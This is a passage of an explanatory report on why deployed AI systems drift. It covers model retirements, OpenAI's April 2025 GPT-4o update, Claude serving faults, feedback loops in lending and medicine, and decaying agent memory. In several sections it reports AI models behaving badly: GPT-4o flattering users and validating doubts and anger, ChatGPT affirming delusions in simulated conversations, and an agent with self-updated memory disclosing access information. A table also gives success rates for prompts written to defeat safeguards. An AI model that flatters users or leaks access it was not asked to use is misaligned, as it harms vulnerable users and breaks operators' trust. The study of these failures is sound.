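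Pinned versions also expire. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days in *Model deprecations*. Once a version is retired, requests to it fail, so the customer's product breaks if the customer changes nothing. The version of Claude Opus 4.1 dated August 5, 2025 was available for exactly one year. OpenAI will shut down the version of GPT-5 dated August 7, 2025 after 16 months, and its August 2024 version of GPT-4o after 29 months. A lender whose borrowers default two or three years into a loan would have to replace such a model before learning how good the model's decisions had been.

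The replacement model may not accept the same requests. Many developers set a low "temperature" to make a model's answers more repeatable, but Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any temperature other than the default. Since October 2026, the newest version of Anthropic's API has rejected the setting altogether. Suppliers have reasons to retire old models, which occupy computers that new models need and are usually less capable. A customer who kept a pinned version for ever would also keep its old knowledge cut-off.

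### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Both versions of each model received the same prompts at a low temperature.

| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
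| Correct on whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Direct answers to sensitive questions | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| The same, with a prompt written to defeat the safeguards | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Programs that passed their tests as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Programs that passed after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

Many readers took the first version of the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* replied that the study had measured changes in behaviour but had not shown a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, which the supplier does not repeat. Suppliers then fine-tune the model repeatedly, which costs less and changes which of those capabilities it displays in response to a given prompt.

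The programming result supports the critics. In June, GPT-4 surrounded its programs with extra characters that make code display neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. The first version of the study counted these programs as failures without checking whether the code itself was right. When Chen and colleagues later removed the extra characters, they found that GPT-4 had improved from 52% to 70%.

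The result on prime numbers is harder to interpret. The first version of the study asked only about primes, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The critics tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers (numbers with smaller factors) and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version could do the task. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%.

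The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. The critics excluded every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where roughly 95% of composites have such a factor. The March version could apparently recognise an easy composite such as 16,450, which is even, and guessed "prime" when it found no obvious factor. The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite and scored close to 50% because half of them were. It had also stopped working through the steps the prompt asked for, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. So GPT-4 did get worse at this task with this prompt, though the test cannot show whether another prompt would have restored the old accuracy.

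When a model stops formatting its answers as expected, it can disrupt a customer's software as much as if it had lost the ability to answer. Chen and colleagues also tested a program that used GPT-4 to look up facts in Wikipedia and expected its replies in a fixed format. In March the model ignored the format, so the program could not read even the correct answers and scored 1.2%. In June it scored 37.8%, but much of that improvement may have come from better formatting.

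Some of the difference between two versions' answers is random variation, which the study measured for one task. GPT-3.5's June version answered 27% of opinion questions differently from its March version. Running the same version twice changed 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June, so the update changed far more answers than chance would have.

Many answers can change even when the total score hardly does. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

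The invented lender could have the same problem. Suppose it screens applicants with a hosted model, and the supplier retires the version it uses. The replacement makes errors on 1% of salaried applicants, down from 2%, and on 20% of self-employed ones, up from 10%. With 9,000 salaried and 1,000 self-employed applicants, errors rise from 280 a year to 290, and their cost rises from $140,000 to $145,000. A manager could accept the new version based on those totals without noticing that it makes twice as many errors on self-employed applicants. If self-employed people later made up 40% of the 10,000 applicants, the new version would make 860 errors a year, compared with 520 for the old one.

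### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled by date. Two years later, OpenAI changed the model inside ChatGPT without changing its name, GPT-4o, and it has published a detailed account of what went wrong. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company retrains a model. OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether the user likes the answer, and OpenAI decides how much each signal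 counts.

The April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback counts for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.77 to 0.63. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.72 to 0.68. The two tie when feedback counts for a third. Neither signal has become less accurate, so someone who checked each one separately would find nothing wrong.

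OpenAI tested the update in four ways before releasing it. Automated tests of mathematics, programming, chat and personality generally looked good. Safety tests concentrated on the harm that malicious users could do with the model, not on whether it agreed too readily with ordinary users in distress. A small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some of the experienced staff who tried the model reported that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it.

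OpenAI had to choose between the good scores and its testers' doubts, and it released the update because the trial users had liked it. The trial was poor evidence against those doubts because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the training had just begun to reward. A model that had learned to please people could therefore be expected to do well. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

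The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it edited the system prompt, a change it could make immediately, and this reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI had not announced the update prominently because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later conceded that its release notes had contained too little information.

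A few weeks later, OpenAI withdrew another update, to its o4-mini model, less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automatic monitoring detected an increase in flagged content. OpenAI was already tracking flagged content, but no part of its release process had measured flattery.

### Six faults in Claude

Anthropic's two reports describe faults that arose without any retraining. Three date from 2025 and three from 2026.

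| Fault | Layer | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Routing | August 5 to September 4, 2025 |
| Wrong characters appeared in answers | Serving software | August 25 to September 2, 2025 |
| The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | Serving software | Late August to September 12, 2025 |
| The model thought for less time by default | Reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7, 2026 |
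| The model lost its earlier reasoning | Memory handling | March 26 to April 10, 2026 |
| The model had to keep its answers short | System prompt | April 16 to April 20, 2026 |

The faults of 2026 affected Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, and two related products. The first fault came from a deliberate change. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium because some users had complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort made the answers slightly less intelligent and much faster. A message inside the product explained the change. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, but most of them left the setting at medium even after Anthropic made the choice more visible. The company reversed the change on April 7.

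The second fault was a bug in a change Anthropic made on March 26 to save computation. When Claude works on a task, the conversation normally keeps a record of its reasoning, so that at each later step the model has the reasons for what it has already done. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once if a user left a session idle for more than an hour, but the bug made it keep deleting at every later step. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing stored results, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

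The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Finding the cause took over a week. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code and related code to two of its own models for review, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

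The third fault came from an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between actions and, in most cases, no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality, and the instruction went live on April 16. The company later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. In one of them the instruction lowered the score by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20. One test among many may well show a drop of that size by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when the drop appears for both models.

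None of the three changes altered the weights or affected customers who used the models through the API. The faults of 2025 did affect the API, which Anthropic lists among the affected services in *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of that incident. A customer could have pinned a version, written its own system prompt and still received worse answers. Willison (2025) noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that a botched upgrade of the serving software had made Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours, and the model's version name did not change in that time.

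The routing fault of 2025 at first sent 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine adjustment on August 29 increased the number, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. An affected user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who used the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud, affecting at most 0.18% of requests through Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% through Google's.

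A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word and then picks one. Anthropic first noticed in December 2024 that its software occasionally dropped the most probable word, and it added a workaround. In August 2025 engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug in another part of the software. That bug could appear or disappear depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

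In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Several faults overlapped, each affecting different users on different dates, so the reports seemed contradictory. In 2025 the tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic then promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use. In 2026 its staff were often using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. It has since promised that more staff will use the public build and that it will test every change to the system prompt.

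A single customer has even less chance of noticing such a fault. The lender receives about 820 applications in 30 days and expects 23 errors. If the supplier sent 16% of the lender's requests to the wrong servers for the whole month, and the model erred twice as often there, the lender would see about four more errors, but its monthly count commonly varies by five through chance alone. The supplier handles millions of requests, so it is much better placed to detect the fault. The fault also affects many customers at once, which matters to anyone who insures several of them.

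### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

Outsiders can test a hosted model without the supplier's help, but they have to decide which layers to test. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examined how ChatGPT responds to people who are slipping into delusions or conspiracy theories. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The team tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each through the chat website and through the API, with 14 opening messages for every combination. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for four negative behaviours, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and four positive ones, such as disagreeing and suggesting professional help, rating the strength of each from 1 to 3.

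ChatGPT-4o behaved very differently through the API and on the website. Its average score for negative behaviour was 12.7 through the API and 7.4 on the website, and it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often on the website. OpenAI had described the API versions as the same models that ChatGPT used. But the website may add its own system prompt, filters and routing, so testing the API can give a misleading picture of how the product behaves.

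Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with earlier results from SpiralBench, the test on which they had based their own. The SpiralBench results were for ChatGPT-5 in mid-August, soon after its release, under the same API name, gpt-5-chat-latest. In August the model showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, but by October that ratio had roughly reversed. The team concludes that safety tests are "practically for naught" if a model can change this much under one name.

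Differences between the two test runs could explain part of the reversal. SpiralBench used 30 opening messages, and the comparison keeps only the 14 that the later study shared, so each result rests on 14 conversations. Kimi K2 wrote its side of the conversation afresh each time. It was instructed to follow the chatbot's lead, so a slightly more cautious first reply could change the whole 20-turn conversation, and a small change in the model could produce a large change in the score. Kimi K2 was also a hosted model, so it too could have changed between August and October.

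The size of the reversal also depends on who grades the conversations. The ten-to-one ratios come from GPT-5's grades. The research assistants, who graded only the October conversations, gave ChatGPT-5 an average of 5.05 for positive behaviour and 1.95 for negative, a ratio of about 2.6 to one.

However, ChatGPT-4o's results were roughly the same in both months. A change in the simulated user or the grading would probably have altered its scores too. But ChatGPT-4o showed almost no positive behaviour, so its scores had little room to fall and might not have reflected small changes in the test.

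OpenAI had also announced a change that fits the result. On October 3, 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable answers in a test about delusions, psychosis and mania rose from 27% for the August version to 93% for the October one. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the gain in everyday use was presumably smaller. The October version did slightly worse on a set of factual questions, where the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%.

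The name gpt-5-chat-latest pointed to whatever version ChatGPT was using, so an update to ChatGPT should have reached the API as well. The October 3 update is probably the main cause of the reversal, but Kirgis and colleagues date their tests only to early October, and OpenAI released the update gradually. If that update was the cause, someone who read the release notes would have known that an August test result was out of date, though not by how much.

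Running both versions side by side with the same simulated user would have separated a change in the model from a change in the test. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked for a pinned version of gpt-5-chat-latest to make this kind of comparison. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, listed two versions of gpt-5-chat, dated August 7 and October 3, 2025, but set both to retire on April 15, 2026. ChatGPT-4o is no longer available for comparison either. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists February 17, 2026 as the scheduled removal date for its API version.

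## Can using a system change how well it works?

People act on a system's outputs, and their actions change the outcomes, the operator's records and the habits of staff and customers. A model that a lender runs itself can therefore get worse because of how the lender uses its predictions, even if the market is steady and the weights stay the same. In the error equation, P(x) and P(y|x) then depend partly on the model itself.

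### Predictions that change their own outcomes

A bank that judges an applicant risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. Most uses of predictive models in lending and medicine fit this description. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the subject, says this happens whenever a model's prediction concerns people, but a prediction has no such effect if nobody acts on it.

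Standard training assumes that inputs and outcomes come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ. Retraining fits a new model to data that the old model helped produce, and using the new model changes the data again.

Suppose the invented lender sets interest rates according to predicted risk. Among one group of borrowers, 10% would default at the lowest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add half a point to the actual risk:

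actual risk = 10% + 0.5 × predicted risk.

The first model, trained on loans at the lowest rate, predicts that 10% of borrowers will default. The lender sets its interest rate based on that prediction, and 15% default. A retrained model predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. The next predicts 17.5%, and 18.75% default. The predictions approach 20%, where they match the outcomes and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable when it is the best model for the data its own use produces.

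Retraining settles down here because each correction causes a new error only half as large. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points of actual risk, the predictions would go from 10% to 22% to 36% and keep rising. The general condition for convergence is

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. Training minimises a measure of error called the loss; γ is its minimum upward curvature, and β limits how fast its slope can change with the parameters or the data. Under this condition, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the single stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the lender's squared error, β equals γ, so ε must be below 1.

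If the condition fails, retraining may still converge, but it is not guaranteed to. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0. A traffic forecast could behave this way if every driver avoided a road whenever it predicted a jam there. The theorem also does not cover most neural networks, because their loss does not have the required shape.

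A stable model is not necessarily a good one. At the lender's stable point, the prediction of 20% is right and the Brier score is 0.16. If the lender had kept predicting 10%, only 15% would have defaulted, and the Brier score would have been 0.13. The lower prediction is wrong but scores better because it causes fewer defaults. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a suitable loss, the stable model and the best one are close together when ε is small. But *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives examples in which predictions match the outcomes they cause yet explain none of the variation between cases.

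### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

A lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the operator's decisions determine which cases get a ground-truth label, the correct answer used to check the model.

The invented lender's model errs on 100 of its 1,000 self-employed applicants. Suppose those errors arise as follows.

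| Decision | Applicants | Would default | Would repay | Lender learns the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 800 | 60 | 740 | Yes |
| Reject | 200 | 160 | 40 | No |

The lender's records show an error rate of 7.5% (60 errors in 800 loans), but the true error rate is 10%. The lender could have measured the true rate directly only by lending to everyone for a trial period. The records also show a default rate of 7.5%, although 22% of the group would default if everyone received a loan.

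A new model trained on these 800 loans can go wrong in two ways. If the old model rejected every freelancer in the first year of business, the new one has no such cases to learn from and has to extrapolate from other borrowers. And if loan officers turned some people down after interviews that weren't recorded in the data, the accepted applicants were safer than rejected ones with the same recorded inputs, so the new model will understate the risk of applicants with those inputs.

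A mistaken rejection can therefore last indefinitely. If first-year freelancers became reliable borrowers, the lender couldn't learn this from its loan records, because it would have made them no loans. It could find out by accepting a random tenth of the people it would normally reject. Of those 20 borrowers, about 16 would default and four would repay, resulting in 12 more errors than before and a cost of $6,000. With only 20 loans, the estimated repayment rate would have a standard error of about nine points. Studies of loan records have the same gap. The LendingClub data that Shoeibi and colleagues used can't show how refused applicants would have behaved, because those applicants never received the loans.

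### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A lender that predicts a borrower will default can cause that default by charging a high interest rate. A hospital's warning can have the opposite effect and prevent the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never becomes dangerously low, and the warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

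Suppose such a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 50 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would ten of the 900 it did not flag. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 30 of the 50 from deteriorating. The records then show 20 correct alarms out of 100, although 50 were correct. They also show that the model caught 20 of the 30 patients who deteriorated, although it caught 50 of the 60 who would have deteriorated without extra treatment. The model predicts as well as it did in testing, but it appears less accurate as the treatment becomes more effective.

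In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured this effect in a simulation where the model's true performance stayed constant. When warnings raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed share of alarms that were correct was about 65% too low, and the observed share of deteriorating patients caught was about 40% too low. They recovered the true figures by estimating how many bad outcomes the treatment had prevented. A hospital could do this only with a reliable estimate of how well the treatment works.

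A hospital that retrains the model on such records can turn an apparent decline into a real one. Patients with alarming symptoms survived because doctors treated them, but the new model learns that the symptoms are fairly harmless. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated this with models that predicted death and acute kidney injury, using 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They varied how often doctors acted on a warning and how often the treatment worked. With the threshold kept where the model caught 90% of the patients with the outcome, they measured specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model left unflagged.

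| What the simulated hospital did | Result |
|---|---|
| Used a model that predicts deaths, then retrained it once | It lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Used a kidney model, then built a model that predicts deaths | The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Used both models at once | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

If specificity had started at 80%, losing 39% of it would raise false alarms from 20 to about 51 in every 100 patients without the outcome. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that the second result arises because preventing one illness also prevents deaths that would have followed from it. Vaid calls the consequence "a model-eat-model world". The models in the simulation were all simple yes-or-no classifiers. Hospitals rarely know in advance how closely doctors will follow a warning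 or how well the treatment will work, so they cannot easily tell where in these ranges they would fall.

A harmful model can also look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital then limits the treatment to patients with the best predicted survival, who in practice are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who would benefit most.

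Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When all of them are treated, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Under the new policy, only 20 of the second group survive, so 20 more people die. The model's AUC still rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. Someone who monitored only the AUC would count the deployment as a success.

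van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, in the setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions. If the predicted probabilities are still right, using the model has not changed anyone's outcome.

### Staff who rely on the system

Users' behaviour can change too. Suppose the lender's loan officers review every decision and at first catch half of the model's 280 errors a year, leaving 140. After a few good years, they check less carefully and catch only a tenth. The number of errors that get through rises to 252, and their cost rises from $70,000 to $126,000, although the model's error rate is still 2.8%.

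Relying on a system may also make people less able to work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The centres switched the AI on or off depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

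Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

AI may not have caused all of this. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may simply have been busier. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, which suggests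 that the doctors mostly missed less dangerous growths, though advanced ones were too rare to be sure.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no loss of skill in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

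| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

When the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results after it stopped using AI differed significantly from its results before it started. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors still used AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unassisted work. A loss of attention might fade once doctors stop using AI altogether. The Norwegian measure also ignored polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding them. The AI did not improve the experienced doctors' results while they had it, so perhaps they never came to depend on it.

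If the Polish result is right, trials may also overstate how much AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Where the same doctors worked both with and without AI, part of that gap could arise because using AI made them worse at working without it.

### Applicants and criminals who adapt

People on the other side of a decision have their own reasons to change. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who alter their data to get a better score, starting from real credit records. Applicants could change some inputs, such as the number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age. Each applicant weighed the benefit of a lower predicted risk against the cost of the change, which gives

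new input = old input − ε × the model's weight on that input.

Applicants change an input more when the model relies on it more heavily. The parameter ε is larger when inputs are easier to change. In the simulation, these changes do not affect whether anyone repays.

Suppose 1,000 applicants have few credit cards and a 5% risk of default, while another 1,000 have many cards and a 15% risk. If the lender's scoring rule leads half the second group to close some accounts, 1,500 people now have few cards, and 125 of them, or 8.3%, will default. This rise in the default rate among people with few cards is an example of concept shift.

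Retraining can cope with applicants who respond predictably, provided their behaviour is not too sensitive to changes in the model. The theory fits fraudsters less well because it assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data both times. A criminal who has learned how to get past a detector will still know how if the operator withdraws it and later brings it back.

Such adaptation is hard to measure. In the malware study described earlier, families that were absent from the detector's training data became much more common. Some malware writers may have been responding to detectors, but new malware would have appeared anyway, and the figures don't show how much of the increase was due to each.

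### Agents that keep notes

An AI agent may store notes, past attempts or documents and reuse them in later tasks, so two customers who start with identical agents can have quite different systems a few months later.

Mistakes can accumulate in this memory. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that when an agent retrieves a record containing a wrong answer, it tends to repeat the error in similar tasks and may make it worse. Suppose the lender's agent sees three freelancers default and notes that freelancers are bad risks. It rejects the next hundred, so nobody learns whether they would have repaid, and the agent gets no evidence against its note.

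Deleting a faulty rule from an agent's memory may not remove the error. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how an agent following such a rule acts wrongly, stores a record of its actions, and later derives the same rule from that record. They gave agents built on three language models ten rounds of practice in simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. On new tasks, agents without such memory succeeded 41% of the time on average. Agents that stored general lessons reached 49%, and agents that stored only records of what had happened reached 54%. Agents that used the records to write fresh advice for each task, then discarded the advice, did best, at 60%.

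The paper's title overstates this result, since memory of every kind helped on average. But stored lessons did serious damage in one case. With the model Llama-4-Scout, an agent that kept the lessons completed 27% of household tasks, compared with 55% for one that discarded them and 29% for one with no memory.

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They gave the model the correct solutions one at a time and had it revise a set of written lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

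When puzzles are chosen because a model has already solved them, its score is likely to fall somewhat on later attempts by chance. A fairer comparison used 33 puzzles and ten runs. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten. Each rewriting of the lessons dropped details or stretched a lesson to cases it did not fit. In a simulated shop, one such lesson led the agent to keep opening the next page of results when it should have bought something, and removing the lesson improved its success rate.

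The team also let a general-purpose programming agent inspect, revise and delete its own memory as it saw fit.

| Model | Without memory | Best result | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Part of each fall from the best score would have appeared without any decay, because the best of many measurements is partly due to luck. Claude Sonnet 5 also finished better than it started. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both ended ten points below their scores without memory.

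Memory can affect an agent's safety as well as its success rate. *SEABench* (2026) compares agents that update their own memory and skills with copies that do not. In one example, the updated agent disclosed access information that its task did not require, while the copy kept it private. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) suggests that agents become less safe when they rely on past experience without questioning it. The countermeasures it tested helped but did not fully restore the agents' original safety.

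Wang and Zhang kept the kind of task constant in their experiments, so they could attribute the changes to memory with more confidence than a company could with a product in use. But their agents worked on games and puzzles with automatic scoring, and Zhang's agents often received correct solutions. Deployed agents rarely do, so they may store more errors. On the other hand, in the harshest tests the agent had to rewrite its lessons after every puzzle, whereas a product may update its notes less often and let users correct them. None of these experiments followed an agent through months of work for real customers, so the lender cannot use them to predict how fast its own agent would get worse.

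## Does ordinary software not change too?

Programmers dealt with software that got worse with age decades before anyone deployed a language model. If ordinary programs drift for the same reasons as AI systems, a bank or hospital could manage both with its existing methods.

Parnas (1994) argues in *Software Aging* that programs age in two ways. He expected other computer scientists to object that a program is a piece of mathematics and mathematics does not decay, which he considers true but hardly relevant. First, owners fail to update their programs to meet changing needs. A program he wrote in 1960 would still do its job perfectly on the right computer, but nobody would use it because users now expect more. Second, people change a program without understanding its design. Each change adds exceptions to the original rules until nobody understands the whole program. In some early systems,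 correcting an error introduced more than one new error on average.

The 1960 program is a weak parallel for drift in AI because its answers stayed right. Lehman (1996), in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, describes a closer one. His eight "laws" grew out of a study of IBM's programming that he began in 1968. The first holds that a program in real use becomes less and less satisfactory unless someone keeps adapting it. Developers build assumptions about the world into a program, often without noticing. As the world changes, more of these assumptions become false, and a program that has worked well for years may suddenly misbehave. Lehman's account also includes feedback from use, because installing a program changes its surroundings.

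Lehman's laws cover what he called E-type programs, which do a job in the real world. Godfrey and German (2013), in *On the evolution of Lehman's Laws*, contrast these with S-type programs, which developers derive from a complete specification and can prove correct. A routine that sorts a list is S-type, while the software in a shop's till is E-type. If the tax law changes and nobody updates the till, it charges the wrong tax. This is concept shift, because the correct tax on the same purchase has changed.

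Lehman had little evidence. He had studied about five systems, with at most about twenty data points each, and he admitted that he called his findings laws partly on intuition. Godfrey and German report that later studies cast doubt on three of the laws, but those three concern the regularity of programmers' work and releases, and the case for software ageing does not depend on them.

### Failure rates that depend on use

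Reliability engineers have long known that a program's failure rate depends on its users. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define a program's operational profile as its inputs and how often each occurs. If both the program and its profile stay the same, the expected number of failures is

expected failures = λ × running time,

where λ is a constant. If the profile changes, λ can change too, even if nobody edits the code. The failure rate per run has the same form as the error equation for models: the sum of P(x) × f(x) over all inputs, where f(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not.

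Suppose the invented lender has an ordinary program that works out a repayment schedule for each of its 10,000 applicants. A bug produces a wrong schedule for anyone who wants to pay more in some months than in others. One in 1,000 salaried applicants and one in 20 self-employed applicants want this. With 9,000 salaried and 1,000 self-employed applicants, the program makes 9 + 50 = 59 errors a year. If the self-employed share rises to 40%, it makes 6 + 200 = 206. The program's errors more than triple, while the same change in applicants less than doubles the screening model's errors.

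Normal testing practice can make such a rise more likely. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, recommends giving the most development effort to the functions people use most. That is sensible, but it leaves rarely used functions the least tested, and they may become heavily used if the mix of users changes.

### Ariane 5 and CrowdStrike

On June 4, 1996, the rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight because of code that had worked on Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the guidance software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large for the format and the guidance unit shut down. Its backup, which ran the same software, had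 already failed in the same way.

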